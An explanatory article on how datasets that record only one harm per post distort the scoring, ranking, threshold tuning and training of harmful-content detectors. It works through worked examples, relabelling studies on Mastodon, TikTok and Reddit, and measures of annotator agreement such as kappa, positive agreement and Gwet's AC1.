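Model A makes no errors but ranks below Model B, which misses half of all the harms but can predict which one an annotator would record. If Model B chose between the two harms in each post at random, it would match the label in about 50 posts, get an F1 of 0.50 and rank second. It has to match more than two thirds of the labels to rank first.

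Real datasets also contain posts with a single harm, on which both models would be right. Let q be the share of harmful posts that contain two harms, and m the share of those in which Model B picks the recorded one. Model A's measured F1 is then 2/(2 + q) and Model B's is 1 − q(1 − m). Model B wins whenever

m > (1 + q) / (2 + q)

As posts with two harms become rarer, Model B can wrongly rank first while matching a smaller share of the labels on those posts. It must match 67 per cent when every post has two harms, 57 per cent when 35 per cent do, and only slightly more than half as q approaches zero. With m at 0.8, its lead shrinks from 0.93 against 0.85 when q is 0.35 to 0.990 against 0.976 when q is 0.05, which is still enough to decide first place.

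F1 rankings can also reverse within one category, even if annotators missed harms completely at random. The next table shows two detectors scored on the 200 threats from the earlier example, with a labelling rate of 0.6.

| | Threats found | False alarms | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 180 | 60 | 0.818 | 0.600 |
| Detector Y | 140 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

Random recording multiplies both detectors' precision by 0.6 and leaves their recall unchanged. F1 depends most on the lower of precision and recall, so precision now matters more than it should, and the cautious detector overtakes the thorough one. The detectors' ranking on precision alone or on recall alone doesn't change.

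There is less evidence about how often missing labels make published rankings wrong. Kou and colleagues compared their detector with the one Cheng and colleagues had developed on Q-A, the dataset of toxic questions. They report that Cheng and colleagues' detector does well against Q-A's single labels but worse against complete ones, where its mean average precision is 0.445, compared with 0.503 for Kou and colleagues' detector. However, they use accuracy for the single labels and mean average precision for the complete ones, so part of the drop may come from the change of measure.

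### Average precision and exact match

Average precision does not depend on a threshold. To compute it, a researcher sorts the posts by the detector's score, calculates the precision at each labelled post down the list, and takes the mean. Mean average precision averages this figure over all categories.

Suppose a detector puts all 200 threats at the top of the list, which gives it a true average precision of 1. If the 120 recorded threats are scattered at random among the 200, its measured average precision is about 0.60. If they all come before the unrecorded ones, it is 1, and if they all come after, it is 0.39. The order of the 200 shouldn't matter, since all are threats, but a detector gets a higher measured score if it places the salient ones first.

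When labels are missing at random, a detector's measured average precision in a category is roughly its true value times the labelling rate, e. Detectors therefore stay in the right order within each category, but their order by mean across categories can change. For example, if the labelling rate is 0.9 for threats and 0.5 for insults, a detector with true average precisions of 0.9 on threats and 0.5 on insults has a true mean of 0.70 and a measured mean of about 0.53. A detector with 0.7 on threats and 0.8 on insults has a higher true mean, 0.75, but a measured mean of only about 0.52. The worse detector ranks first because it does better on threats, which are labelled more completely.

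Some researchers report the area under the ROC curve instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen post with the harm gets a higher score than a randomly chosen post without it. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how unlabelled positives affect it. If β is the share of unlabelled posts that actually contain the harm, and recording is random, then

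measured area = (1 − β) × true area + β/2

The second term comes from comparisons between recorded and unrecorded threats, where the detector ranks the recorded one higher only half the time. In the 1,000-post example, 80 of the 880 unlabelled posts contain threats, so β is 0.09 and a perfect detector gets a ROC area of 0.95. The ROC area falls far less than precision does, because the unrecorded threats are a small share of all the unlabelled posts but a large share of the detector's reports.

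Under the formula, random omissions also can't change the order of two detectors on the same data, because it adjusts both scores along the same upward-sloping line. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, claim that they can, and give an example with 5,000 labelled positives and 45,000 unlabelled items. If all the unlabelled items count as negative, one model has an ROC area of 72.5 per cent and the other 73.2. If a tenth of them are positive, the areas become 75.5 and 74.7, and the order switches. But the formula from Jain and colleagues turns the first pair into 75.0 and 75.8, in the same order. Both papers assume random recording, so missing labels alone don't explain the reversal, though biased recording could produce one.

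Missing labels distort exact-match scores most, because a post counts as correct only if the detector's categories are identical to the recorded ones. With one recorded label per post, a perfect detector is marked wrong on every post that contains two or more harms. On the 100 posts with two harms each, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.80, whereas with complete labels Model A would score 1 and Model B would score 0.

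### Thresholds tuned on incomplete labels

Developers often try several thresholds on a validation set, a labelled sample reserved for such choices, and keep the one with the highest F1. If the validation set has missing labels, developers will tend to choose a threshold that is too high.

The earlier detector finds 160 of 200 threats with 20 false alarms. Lowering its threshold slightly would add 40 borderline posts to its reports, 20 of them threats. True F1 would rise from 0.842 to 0.857, so the lower threshold is better. But if annotators recorded a random 60% of threats, only 12 of the 20 extra threats would have labels, and measured F1 would fall from 0.640 to 0.635. A developer choosing by measured F1 would keep the higher threshold and miss those 20 threats.

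The formula for F1 implies that reporting an extra group of posts raises true F1 if the share of them that contain the harm is more than half the current F1, which here means more than 0.42. On incomplete labels, the share that have a label must be more than half the measured F1, which means more than 0.32. If annotators record six threats in ten, at least 53 per cent of the group must be real threats for measured F1 to rise. Reporting a group in which between 42 and 53 per cent of the posts are threats therefore raises true F1 but lowers measured F1.

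Developers who aim for a minimum precision have a worse problem. If annotators label a random 60% of threats, measured precision can't rise much above 0.6 at any threshold. A developer who insists on 0.8 will either give up on the detector or set the threshold so high that the few remaining reports reach the target by luck. If annotators are more likely to label salient threats, raising the threshold can work, but partly because it restricts the detector to threats that annotators would have noticed anyway.

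### Training on single positive labels

Detectors usually learn from labels that annotators collected in the same way as the test labels. When annotators miss certain harms in both sets, a detector learns not to report those harms and then scores better on the test for leaving them out.

Researchers have studied missing labels mostly with images. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) considers training sets in which each image has one correct label and no information about the other categories. The usual approach assumes that every unrecorded category is absent. During training, the model gives each category a probability f, and the penalty, called the loss, is −log f if the dataset records the category and −log(1 − f) if it does not. When a category is present but unrecorded, the loss grows as f approaches 1, so training lowers a probability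 that should be high.

How far it pushes depends on how often the label is missing. Suppose that a large group of similar posts all contain a threat and an insult, and that annotators recorded the threat in 70 per cent of them and the insult in 30 per cent. For the insult, the average penalty is

−0.3 log f − 0.7 log(1 − f)

The training loss for the insult is lowest when f = 0.3, and the loss for the threat is lowest at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the trained detector therefore reports the threat in every post and never reports the insult. If annotators labelled the test posts in the same way, its F1 is 0.70, while a detector that reported both harms would get 0.667. Ordinary training has produced a detector like Model B, and it ranks first on the test.

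*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier trained this way estimates the probability that an item has a label, when the goal is the probability that the item is positive. Bekker and Davis explain that with random recording, the first probability is e times the second, so the right threshold is 0.5 × e rather than 0.5. If e is 0.6, a post with a 70 per cent chance of being a threat scores 0.42, and a threshold of 0.5 excludes it. If e is below 0.5, no post should reach 0.5. A lower threshold solves this only when recording is random. Otherwise, a subtle threat that annotators record 30 per cent of the time scores at most 0.3, and it can rank below a post with only an even chance of being a blatant threat.

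Cole and colleagues measured how much missing labels hurt performance on four image datasets. They kept one randomly chosen label for each training image and deleted the rest, but left the validation and test labels complete. For comparison, they trained a version of the model that also had a list of the categories truly absent from each image, so it never learned to treat a present category as absent. The table gives the mean average precision of each version, in per cent.

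| Labels used in training | VOC12 | COCO | NUS | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| One present category and all the absent ones | 87.1 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
| One present category, the rest assumed absent | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |

On COCO the score falls by 11.7 points in total, 5.3 from having fewer positive labels and 6.4 from false absences. The false absences cause this much loss even though they are only about 2 in every 79 assumed absences, since COCO has 80 categories and an average of 2.9 per image. On CUB, where an image has 31 attributes on average, most of the loss comes from having fewer positive labels.

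One label per item can still be enough to train on if the developer doesn't treat the others as absent. Cole and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network on VOC12, using a method that estimates the missing labels during training. The network scored 86.5, against 86.7 with complete labels, a set twenty times as large. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased estimate of the loss from one label per item and reports good results on twelve datasets.

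These methods would show little improvement on a test set with one label per example. A detector that recovers the missing harms reports more of them, and the extra reports count as errors when the test labels are incomplete. Cole and colleagues could measure the improvement because their test labels were complete. They also used complete validation labels to choose their training settings. A developer whose validation set records one harm per post might well reject the better method.

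Random deletion also makes the problem easier than it is in practice. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) points out that the standard benchmarks all keep a random label, and proposes tests that imitate annotators' preferences instead. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Liu, Perantoni and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images, for which annotators often mark only the dominant type of land. It trains on two versions of the data, one with random labels and one with dominant labels.

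For harmful text, Kou and colleagues had six experts pick the most salient category for each training prompt. One prompt asks how to exploit minors for illegal financial schemes, but its only label is illegal activity, so a model trained on it learns to overlook child exploitation. Their detector predicts the missing labels and then trains on those predictions. Their proof that this beats training on the single labels assumes that the predictions are at least as accurate as treating unrecorded harms as absent, but that assumption is in doubt.

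The experiments are better evidence. On the completely labelled version of Q-A, a standard language model trained with the ordinary loss reached a mean average precision of 0.238, and their detector reached 0.503. Guessing labels explains only part of this difference, since their detector scored 0.437 without any of its three special components. Their detector also uses the frequency of each harm, and how often harms occur together, from a completely labelled validation set, which the developer of an ordinary single-label dataset doesn't have.

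## How much harm goes unrecorded

The size of these errors depends on how many harms a typical harmful post contains and how many of them the dataset records. A single-label dataset gives neither number, so researchers have to have annotators relabel the posts, marking every harm that applies.

In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) made an early case for labelling each harm separately. They released more than 40,000 tweets about immigration from the US and the UK, with six labels for different aspects of incivility and intolerance. Most datasets had a single yes/no label, for hate or for incivility, and they thought researchers too often designed annotation to save time or to make annotators agree. They also pointed out that earlier research on incivility had grouped swearing with personal insults, stereotyping and hate speech. A yes/no label that covers several harms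 doesn't show which ones are present, and a label for only one harm makes the others look absent. Separate labels solve both problems. Models trained on the six labels matched or beat existing results on benchmark datasets, so the extra detail did not make detection worse.

### The same posts labelled twice

The most direct way to count unrecorded harms is to label the same posts under both schemes. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, did this with 3,000 English posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network. They used four categories: benign, toxic, spam and negative, the last of which covers expressions of anger, frustration or despair. Each post got exactly one of the four under the single-label scheme and any number of them under the multi-label scheme. (Each post also got a binary label, benign or harmful.)

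| Category | Single-label | Multi-label | Single-label count as a share of multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 755 | 1,202 | 0.63 |
| Toxic | 259 | 532 | 0.49 |
| Spam | 188 | 371 | 0.51 |
| All three harms | 1,202 | 2,105 | 0.57 |

If the multi-label annotation is complete and includes every label from the single-label scheme, the last column gives the labelling rates. In that case, the single-label scheme records just over half of the harms, and it records a larger share of negative posts than of toxic posts or spam.

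Zhang and colleagues report that 980 posts, or 32.7 per cent, have two or more labels. That isn't the share with several harms, because "benign" counts as a label and many posts are both benign and something else. Leaving "benign" out, 539 posts have at least two harms. They make up 18 per cent of all the posts and 34 per cent of the 1,563 posts with any harm. (The count assumes that 399 posts are both negative and toxic. The published breakdown gives 339, but only 399 agrees with its own totals.)

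The 34 per cent is close to the 35 per cent in Mo and colleagues' GuardZoo, although GuardZoo has fifteen harm categories and the Mastodon data has three.

The single-label scheme marks 1,798 posts as benign, but only 1,437 are labelled benign and nothing else under the multi-label scheme. At least 361 harmful posts therefore have no recorded harm when annotators can give only one label. These posts account for about 40 per cent of the 903 missing labels, and the rest are mostly second harms on posts labelled with another harm.

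These omissions also affect safe/unsafe scoring, because flagging any of the 361 posts counts as a false positive.

It is debatable how many of the 361 are real omissions. One post that Zhang and colleagues labelled both benign and toxic swears while praising a television show, and posts labelled both benign and spam tend to be full of links or hashtags. A moderator would probably leave most of these alone, though the first post still contains the swearing that a detector of bad language is meant to find.

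### How many harms per post

Kou and colleagues used a much longer list of fourteen harms. For their validation and test sets, ten annotators marked every category they thought applied to an item. After a majority vote, the 15,063 items had 24,034 labels, about 1.6 each. The items include toxic questions from Q-A, chatbot answers and a further set of prompts. Compared with the original single labels on Q-A, the counts changed most clearly for hateful or violent content and for physical harm.

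The precision ceiling of 0.63 for this average is based on the assumptions that every item has a label and that all the labels are harms, but neither is certain.

"None of the above" is one of the fifteen categories, so the 24,034 labels include some on harmless items. Let u be the share of items whose only label is "none of the above". If every item has at least one label, the average number of harms per harmful item is

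L = (1.596 − u) / (1 − u)

If a fifth of the items are harmless, L is 1.74 and the ceiling falls to 0.57. If two fifths are harmless, L is 1.99 and the ceiling is 0.50.

An item can also end up with no label. Annotators vote on each category separately, so if four choose fraud, three choose economic harm and three choose "none of the above", nothing gets a majority. Kou and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If any items have no label, the others average more than 1.6 labels, which also lowers the ceiling. If the published totals are right, the ceiling is therefore at most 0.63.

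The totals need checking, because the paper's table of dataset sizes lists only 10,000 validation and test items. Dividing 24,034 labels by 10,000 gives 2.4 per item and a ceiling of 0.42. The detectors' published scores can help decide between the two figures. One of these scores, coverage error, is how many places down a detector's ranked list of categories one must go, on average, to reach every category in an item's labels. An item with three labels needs at least three places, and at least four if the top-ranked category is not in the labels. The average number of labels therefore can't exceed the coverage error minus the share of items whose top-ranked category is not in their labels.

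For Kou and colleagues' own detector, this gives a maximum of 2.5 labels per item for the Q-A questions, 1.6 for the chatbot answers and 2.1 for the third set. Weighting these by the set sizes in the table gives an overall maximum of 2.2. If the validation sets resemble the test sets, an average of 2.4 is impossible, so 1.6 is the more believable figure.

### Harms that ten annotators still missed

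Some of Kou and colleagues' examples suggest that the new labels are incomplete, so the 1.6 may undercount the harms. One prompt asks how to trick someone into sending money online without making them suspicious. Its only label is illegal activity, although the definition of fraudulent or deceptive activity explicitly includes scams. Their detector reported illegal activity, fraud and economic harm. Fraud is clearly correct and economic harm is at least reasonable, but both count as false positives on a test set made to prevent this kind of error.

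Another prompt asks how to get someone's bank account information without their knowledge. It is labeled illegal activity and fraud, but not privacy violation. Other labels seem wrong, such as hateful or violent content on a request for an actress's home address. Wrong labels raise the average and missing ones lower it, so 1.6 could be too high or too low.

The workload may explain some of these mistakes. An annotator who spent ten seconds on each of 15,063 items would need 42 hours, and ten seconds is little time to consider fifteen categories. The recruitment form describes sessions of about an hour and offers 100 dollars for completing the task. Kou and colleagues publish no measure of how well the annotators agreed.

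The choice of annotators could also affect the labels. All sixteen annotators were men from the same country, and most were not native English speakers. Kou and colleagues argue that gender is unlikely to affect the labels because the task is objective. This argument is hard to accept for categories such as hateful content, where annotators have to decide whether a remark about women is an insult.

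### Naming one harm or all of them

The appendix to Kou and colleagues' paper allows a fairer comparison of their detector with Cheng and colleagues', because it reports several measures of how both perform on the complete labels. One is the share of questions for which the detector's top category is among the labels. A detector can do well on this measure without ever finding a second harm. The table gives the results on Q-A for three versions of each detector, built on different language models.

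| Language model | Top category correct, Cheng and colleagues | Top category correct, Kou and colleagues | Mean average precision, Cheng and colleagues | Mean average precision, Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.5% | 73.4% | 0.445 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 | 70.8% | 72.1% | 0.432 | 0.464 |
| DeepSeek | 65.6% | 65.2% | 0.321 | 0.366 |

The two detectors are almost equally good at naming one correct harm. The gap is wider on mean average precision, which requires a detector to rank posts correctly in every category. With DeepSeek, Cheng and colleagues' detector is 0.4 points ahead on the top category but clearly behind on mean average precision. That small lead could easily be chance, since Kou and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed.

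These results fit the idea that single-label scoring hides differences in how well detectors find further harms, but they don't prove it. Mean average precision weights every category equally, while the top-category measure weights every question equally, so part of the wider gap could come from how well detectors find rare harms, even on questions that contain only one harm.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is an even more extreme case. Its top category was correct for 74.0 per cent of the Q-A questions, more than for any detector in the table, but its mean average precision was only 0.30. Mean average precision is an unfair test of GPT-4o because Kou and colleagues had converted its answers into a plain yes or no for each category, which left no scores for ranking the posts.

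The Mastodon posts can also be used to compare scores under the two schemes. Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 8B a prompt with 48 labelled example posts, each with a reason for its label. The table shows the model's F1 score in each category.

| Category | Single-label | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| Negative | 0.639 | 0.859 |
| Toxic | 0.563 | 0.837 |
| Spam | 0.834 | 0.795 |
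| Average weighted by number of posts | 0.814 | 0.867 |

(On the binary labels, the model had an F1 of 0.875 for harmful posts.)

The improvement is in the two categories that overlap most, toxic and negative. Under the single-label scheme, the model labelled many toxic posts as negative and some negative posts as toxic. But 415 of the 532 toxic posts are also negative, so many of these answers were probably correct even though they differed from the recorded label, as Zhang and colleagues also suspect.

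However, the model's answers differed between the two schemes. The model received different instructions and differently labelled examples, and under the multi-label scheme it could report several categories. The table therefore shows the combined effect of changing the task and the labels.

F1 also tends to rise when a category becomes more common. A hypothetical detector that finds 80 per cent of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others has an F1 of 0.69 if 259 of the 3,000 posts are toxic, and 0.79 if 532 are. Its F1 rises by 0.10 even though the detector hasn't improved. The actual gain for toxic posts was 0.27.

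Even with multi-label annotation, the model gave exactly the right set of categories for only 70.7 per cent of posts.

### A second category on the form

Annotators can also record a main harm and an optional second one. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used this approach in a study of what TikTok shows to people of different ages in France, Italy and Sweden. They wanted a language model to label the videos, so they first compared several models with human annotators on 300 videos, 100 from each country. Two native speakers per country labelled each video as harmful or not harmful. For a harmful video, they had to choose a primary category from thirteen based on TikTok's guidelines, and could add a secondary one.

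The two annotators agreed on whether a video was harmful in 80.3 per cent of cases and settled the other 59 by discussion. Kappa was 0.54 overall, and 0.42 for France, 0.48 for Sweden and 0.65 for Italy. These figures do not measure agreement on categories.

Saffari and Pierri treated disagreements about categories differently. When both annotators considered a video harmful but chose different primary categories, the final labels kept both. If one annotator chose nudity and the other chose sexually suggestive content, a single-label dataset would have to drop one of these. Keeping both avoids that, but users of the labels can't tell whether the video contains two harms or the annotators had different names for the same one.

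The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave one category for each video it classified as harmful. Gemini and the annotators both labelled 52 videos as harmful. Gemini's category matched the annotators' primary category for 15 of these videos (29 per cent) and either of their two categories for 28 (54 per cent). If the form had accepted only one category, 37 of Gemini's answers would have looked wrong, including 13 that matched the annotators' second category.

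The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from about 18 to 42 per cent for the primary category and from about 40 to 67 per cent for either category. Allowing two correct answers also makes a chance match more likely. The comparison leaves out 48 videos that the annotators considered harmful but Gemini did not, and these may have been harder to categorise.

The remaining 24 mismatches may not be serious errors. Saffari and Pierri found that when Gemini disagreed with the primary label, it usually chose a neighbouring category, such as nudity instead of sexually suggestive content.

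The study's main results depend on Gemini, which labelled more than 5,000 videos and again gave each harmful video only one category. Sexually suggestive content was the most common category for every country and age group, at between 22 and 50 per cent of the harmful videos. These percentages count only what Gemini judged to be the main harm in each video. If dangerous stunts often appear in videos that are also sexually suggestive, for example, the study would undercount the stunts.

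### Broad categories and selected posts

The number of unrecorded harms depends heavily on the category list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) used one of the longest, with 12 categories and 47 subcategories of harm caused by AI systems. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, applied this list to 575,000 Reddit posts. Most of the posts describe a harm, such as a scam or a data leak, and are not themselves harmful, but they raise the same labelling problem. The model could give a post several labels if its confidence in each was at least 70 per cent.

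Two researchers reviewed 60 of the posts, which had 129 labels in total. For each post, they judged whether all, some or none of the labels were correct. They agreed on 71.7 per cent of the posts and settled the rest by discussion. They concluded that 115 of the labels (89.2 per cent) were correct, or about 1.9 per post.

The review checked only labels that the model had assigned, so it could find wrong labels but not missing ones. The 60 posts may therefore contain more than 1.9 harms each on average. But Rowe and colleagues chose the posts so that every category and subcategory appeared at least once, which favours posts with many labels. For example, if half of all posts had one label and half had three, the average would be 2. Picking labels at random and looking up their posts would give an average of 2.5, because a post with three labels is three times as likely to come up. As an estimate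 for the whole collection, 1.9 could therefore be too high or too low.

A single broad category can account for much of the overlap. User frustration, the most common label in the Reddit data, applies to 45 per cent of posts. Rowe and colleagues explain that people who describe some other harm are often frustrated as well. Similarly, "illegal activity" in Kou and colleagues' list appears on more than half of the 36 example prompts in their appendix, usually with a more specific harm such as fraud.

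In the Mastodon data, the broad category is "negative". Only 6 of the 532 toxic posts have no other label. Removing the "negative" category would reduce the share of harmful posts with more than one harm from 34 to 13 per cent, without changing any posts. The next table shows how this affects the highest precision a perfect detector can reach when a dataset records one harm per harmful post.

| Posts | Harm categories | Harms per harmful post | Precision ceiling |
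|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon, without "negative" | 2 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Mastodon, all harms | 3 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Kou and colleagues' validation and test sets | 14 | at least 1.6 | at most 0.63 |
| Reddit, 60 reviewed posts | 59 | about 1.9 | about 0.52 |

Rows with longer lists have more harms per post, but their posts and annotators also differ. Only the two Mastodon rows isolate the effect of the list.

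The average counts all missing labels equally, although some matter much more than others. A moderator loses little if a toxic post lacks the "negative" label, because the "toxic" label already gives a reason to act. But if a post about an illegal business lacks the label for child exploitation, the dataset omits the most important fact about the post. A detector that flags the unlabeled harm loses the same amount of measured precision in both cases.

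How researchers select posts also affects the count. Zhang and colleagues used Llama to sort 15,000 random posts into harmful and benign. Llama labelled only 16 per cent harmful, but the researchers took half of the 3,000 posts they studied from that group to have enough harmful ones. Harms that Llama detects are therefore over-represented. If Llama detects posts with two harms more easily than posts with one, the 34 per cent is too high for Mastodon as a whole.

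Applying Kou and colleagues' figure of 1.6 to a dataset of short insults from comment sections would be guesswork, even if its annotators had used the same fourteen harm categories. Q-A consists of questions that people wrote to provoke a chatbot. A request for help with a crime can easily involve an illegal act, a victim and a deception, while a short insult may contain only one harm.

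## What annotator agreement shows about each harm category

Whether a post is labeled with one harm or two can depend on who labels it, so dataset developers often have several people label the same posts and publish a measure of how well they agree. Low agreement on a category suggests that a detector's score there depends on whose labels it is scored against. High agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are complete, because annotators who all leave out the same harm still agree with each other.

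The measure also has to cover each category separately, which the kappas in Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit do not.

### Two categories with the same raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of posts on which two annotators give the same answer. It is nearly always high for rare harms, because both leave most posts unmarked. In this invented example, two annotators check 1,000 posts for scams and for adult content.

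| | Scam | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark it | 6 | 36 |
| Only the first marks it | 14 | 14 |
| Only the second marks it | 14 | 14 |
| Neither marks it | 966 | 936 |
| Raw agreement | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Positive agreement | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Kappa compares the raw agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

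Each annotator marks 2 per cent of the posts as scams. If they did so at random, they would both mark 0.04 per cent of posts and both leave 96.04 per cent unmarked, so Pe is 0.9608. Kappa is then 0.0112 / 0.0392, or 0.29. For adult content, each annotator marks 5 per cent, Pe is 0.905, and kappa is 0.71.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and estimates chance agreement from each one's own rate of marking the category. Fleiss' kappa uses the average rate and works for any number of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between annotators on the same post and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle posts that some annotators skipped and can give partial credit for partial agreement. For a yes/no category and a large sample, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. In the example, all three measures round to the same values.

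Positive agreement ignores the posts that neither annotator marked:

positive agreement = 2 × both / (2 × both + only first + only second)

The annotators made 40 scam marks between them, and 12 of these were on posts that the other annotator also marked, which gives 0.30.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes/no category, the chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of posts that annotators mark. Some researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. But AC1 is hard to interpret for rare harms. If the two annotators each marked a random 2 per cent of posts as scams, their AC1 would be 0.96, close to the 0.97 in the table.

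AC1 also depends on how many unused categories the list contains. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. AC1 is 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 without the 20 types that nobody used. A coefficient based on Fleiss' kappa is 0.23 in both cases.

Kappa falls when a harm becomes rarer, even if the annotators stay equally careful. Suppose each annotator independently marks 80 per cent of the scams and 2 per cent of the other posts as scams. Their kappa is 0.62 if 100 of the 1,000 posts are scams, but 0.35 if only 20 are. The drop reflects less reliable labels. With 20 scams, more than half of the posts each annotator marks aren't scams, compared with 18 per cent when there are 100. A kappa measured on one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another where the harm is more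 or less common.

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which agreement would be "fair" for the scam labels and "substantial" for the adult content labels. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch admitted their bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1.

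### Scams and adult content on Twitter

The invented numbers resemble a real case. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) studied 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and for 300,000 of the tweets they also marked scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97 per cent for both, but Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content across eight languages.

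Tonneau and colleagues explain that scams are rare and harder to label consistently. Agreement also varied widely between groups of annotators, which the averages don't show. Kappa for scams was 0.13 in Indonesian, 0.39 in Arabic, and 0.62 in a separate sample of English tweets from India. For adult content it ranged from 0.34 in Nigeria to 0.92 in Turkish. A developer therefore can't assume that labels for a category are reliable just because another team's annotators agreed on that category.

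They do not report positive agreement, but it can be worked out approximately. If p is again the average share of posts that annotators mark, Fleiss' kappa and positive agreement are related by

kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

For a rare harm, p is close to zero, so the two are nearly equal. With raw agreement above 97 per cent, the averages imply positive agreement of about 0.26 for scams and 0.72 for adult content.

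### A human reference point for detectors

Positive agreement equals the F1 of one annotator scored against the other. If the second annotator's scam marks are the labels and the first annotator is the detector, there are 6 true positives, 14 false positives and 14 false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.30. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) lists "F1-score" as another name for positive agreement.

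Annotator agreement gives each harm category a human reference point. If the labels come from one annotator, a second annotator would get an F1 of 0.30 for scams and 0.72 for adult content. A detector that gets 0.45 for scams and 0.60 for adult content is therefore above the human level on scams and below it on adult content, even though its scam score is lower.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to argue that, contrary to a common claim, a model can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), they showed that a model can reach an F1 of 67 per cent where people reach 57 per cent.

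A detector can beat the reference point most easily when a dataset keeps the majority vote of several annotators. The next table is based on 1,000 posts, 100 of them scams, and the annotators described earlier, who each mark 80 per cent of the scams and 2 per cent of the other posts. It assumes everyone's mistakes are independent.

| | F1 against one annotator | F1 against the majority of three |
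|---|---|---|
| A detector as accurate as one annotator | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| A perfect detector | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The positive agreement between two annotators is 0.66. A detector that is as accurate as they are gets 0.76 against the majority label, because the vote removes many individual mistakes. The detector would therefore seem to beat people when it is only as good as they are. For a fair comparison, a developer has to score each annotator against a majority label too, and leave out that annotator's own vote, because an annotator whose vote is included gets 0.82.

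The effect also appears in real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models first with each of three human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. Using the majority vote raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, even though the models' answers did not change.

A higher score against the majority label still doesn't prove that a detector is closer to the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the true labels, which nobody observes, from its agreement with a combined human label, and points out that many benchmarks confuse the two. If all three annotators tend to overlook the same subtle scams, the majority label will usually miss them too, and a detector that finds them will have lower measured precision because its correct detections are counted as false positives.

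### Partial credit for sets of labels

With multi-label annotation, two annotators can agree on one harm in a post and disagree on another. The simplest way to compare their answers is to count the categories on which they match, but with a long list this gives credit mostly for harms that neither considered. Jaccard similarity is the number of categories both annotators marked, divided by the number at least one marked. MASI, a measure designed for sets of labels, reduces the Jaccard similarity if the sets differ, multiplying it by 2/3 if one set contains the other and by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a category the other lacks.

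The table applies these measures to the prompt about harming a neighbour, with fourteen harm categories.

| One annotator | The other annotator | Share of categories matched | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three harms | Hateful or violent content | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| All three harms | Hateful or violent content, malware | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Hateful or violent content | Physical harm | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

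The top and bottom rows have the same share of matched categories, although the annotators agree about one harm in the top row and none in the bottom row. MASI penalizes the top row less than the middle one because the second annotator in the top row only left harms out and added none.

Neither Jaccard nor MASI corrects for chance agreement, so researchers usually subtract them from 1 to get distances, which they use in Krippendorff's alpha. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) did this for two coders who could assign several intentions to each metaphor, and got an alpha of 0.77. This is below the 0.8 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for reliable labels, but the study follows later researchers who doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose.

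An overall agreement figure can hide an unreliable category. Menzner and Leidner prove that if the overall coefficient counts matched categories and corrects for chance using average rates, it is a weighted average of the kappas for each category. Each category's weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is its average rate, so rare harms count for little. For the scams and adult content in the first example, the overall figure is 0.58, but kappa for scams is 0.29.

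### Five categories of election posts

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) reports annotator agreement for each category of USE24-XD, a multi-label dataset of nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election. Six language models answered a yes/no question about each of five categories, and the published labels come from majority votes among three models. At least one category applies to 60 per cent of the posts and two or more apply to 22 per cent, so 37 per cent of the posts with a label have more than one.

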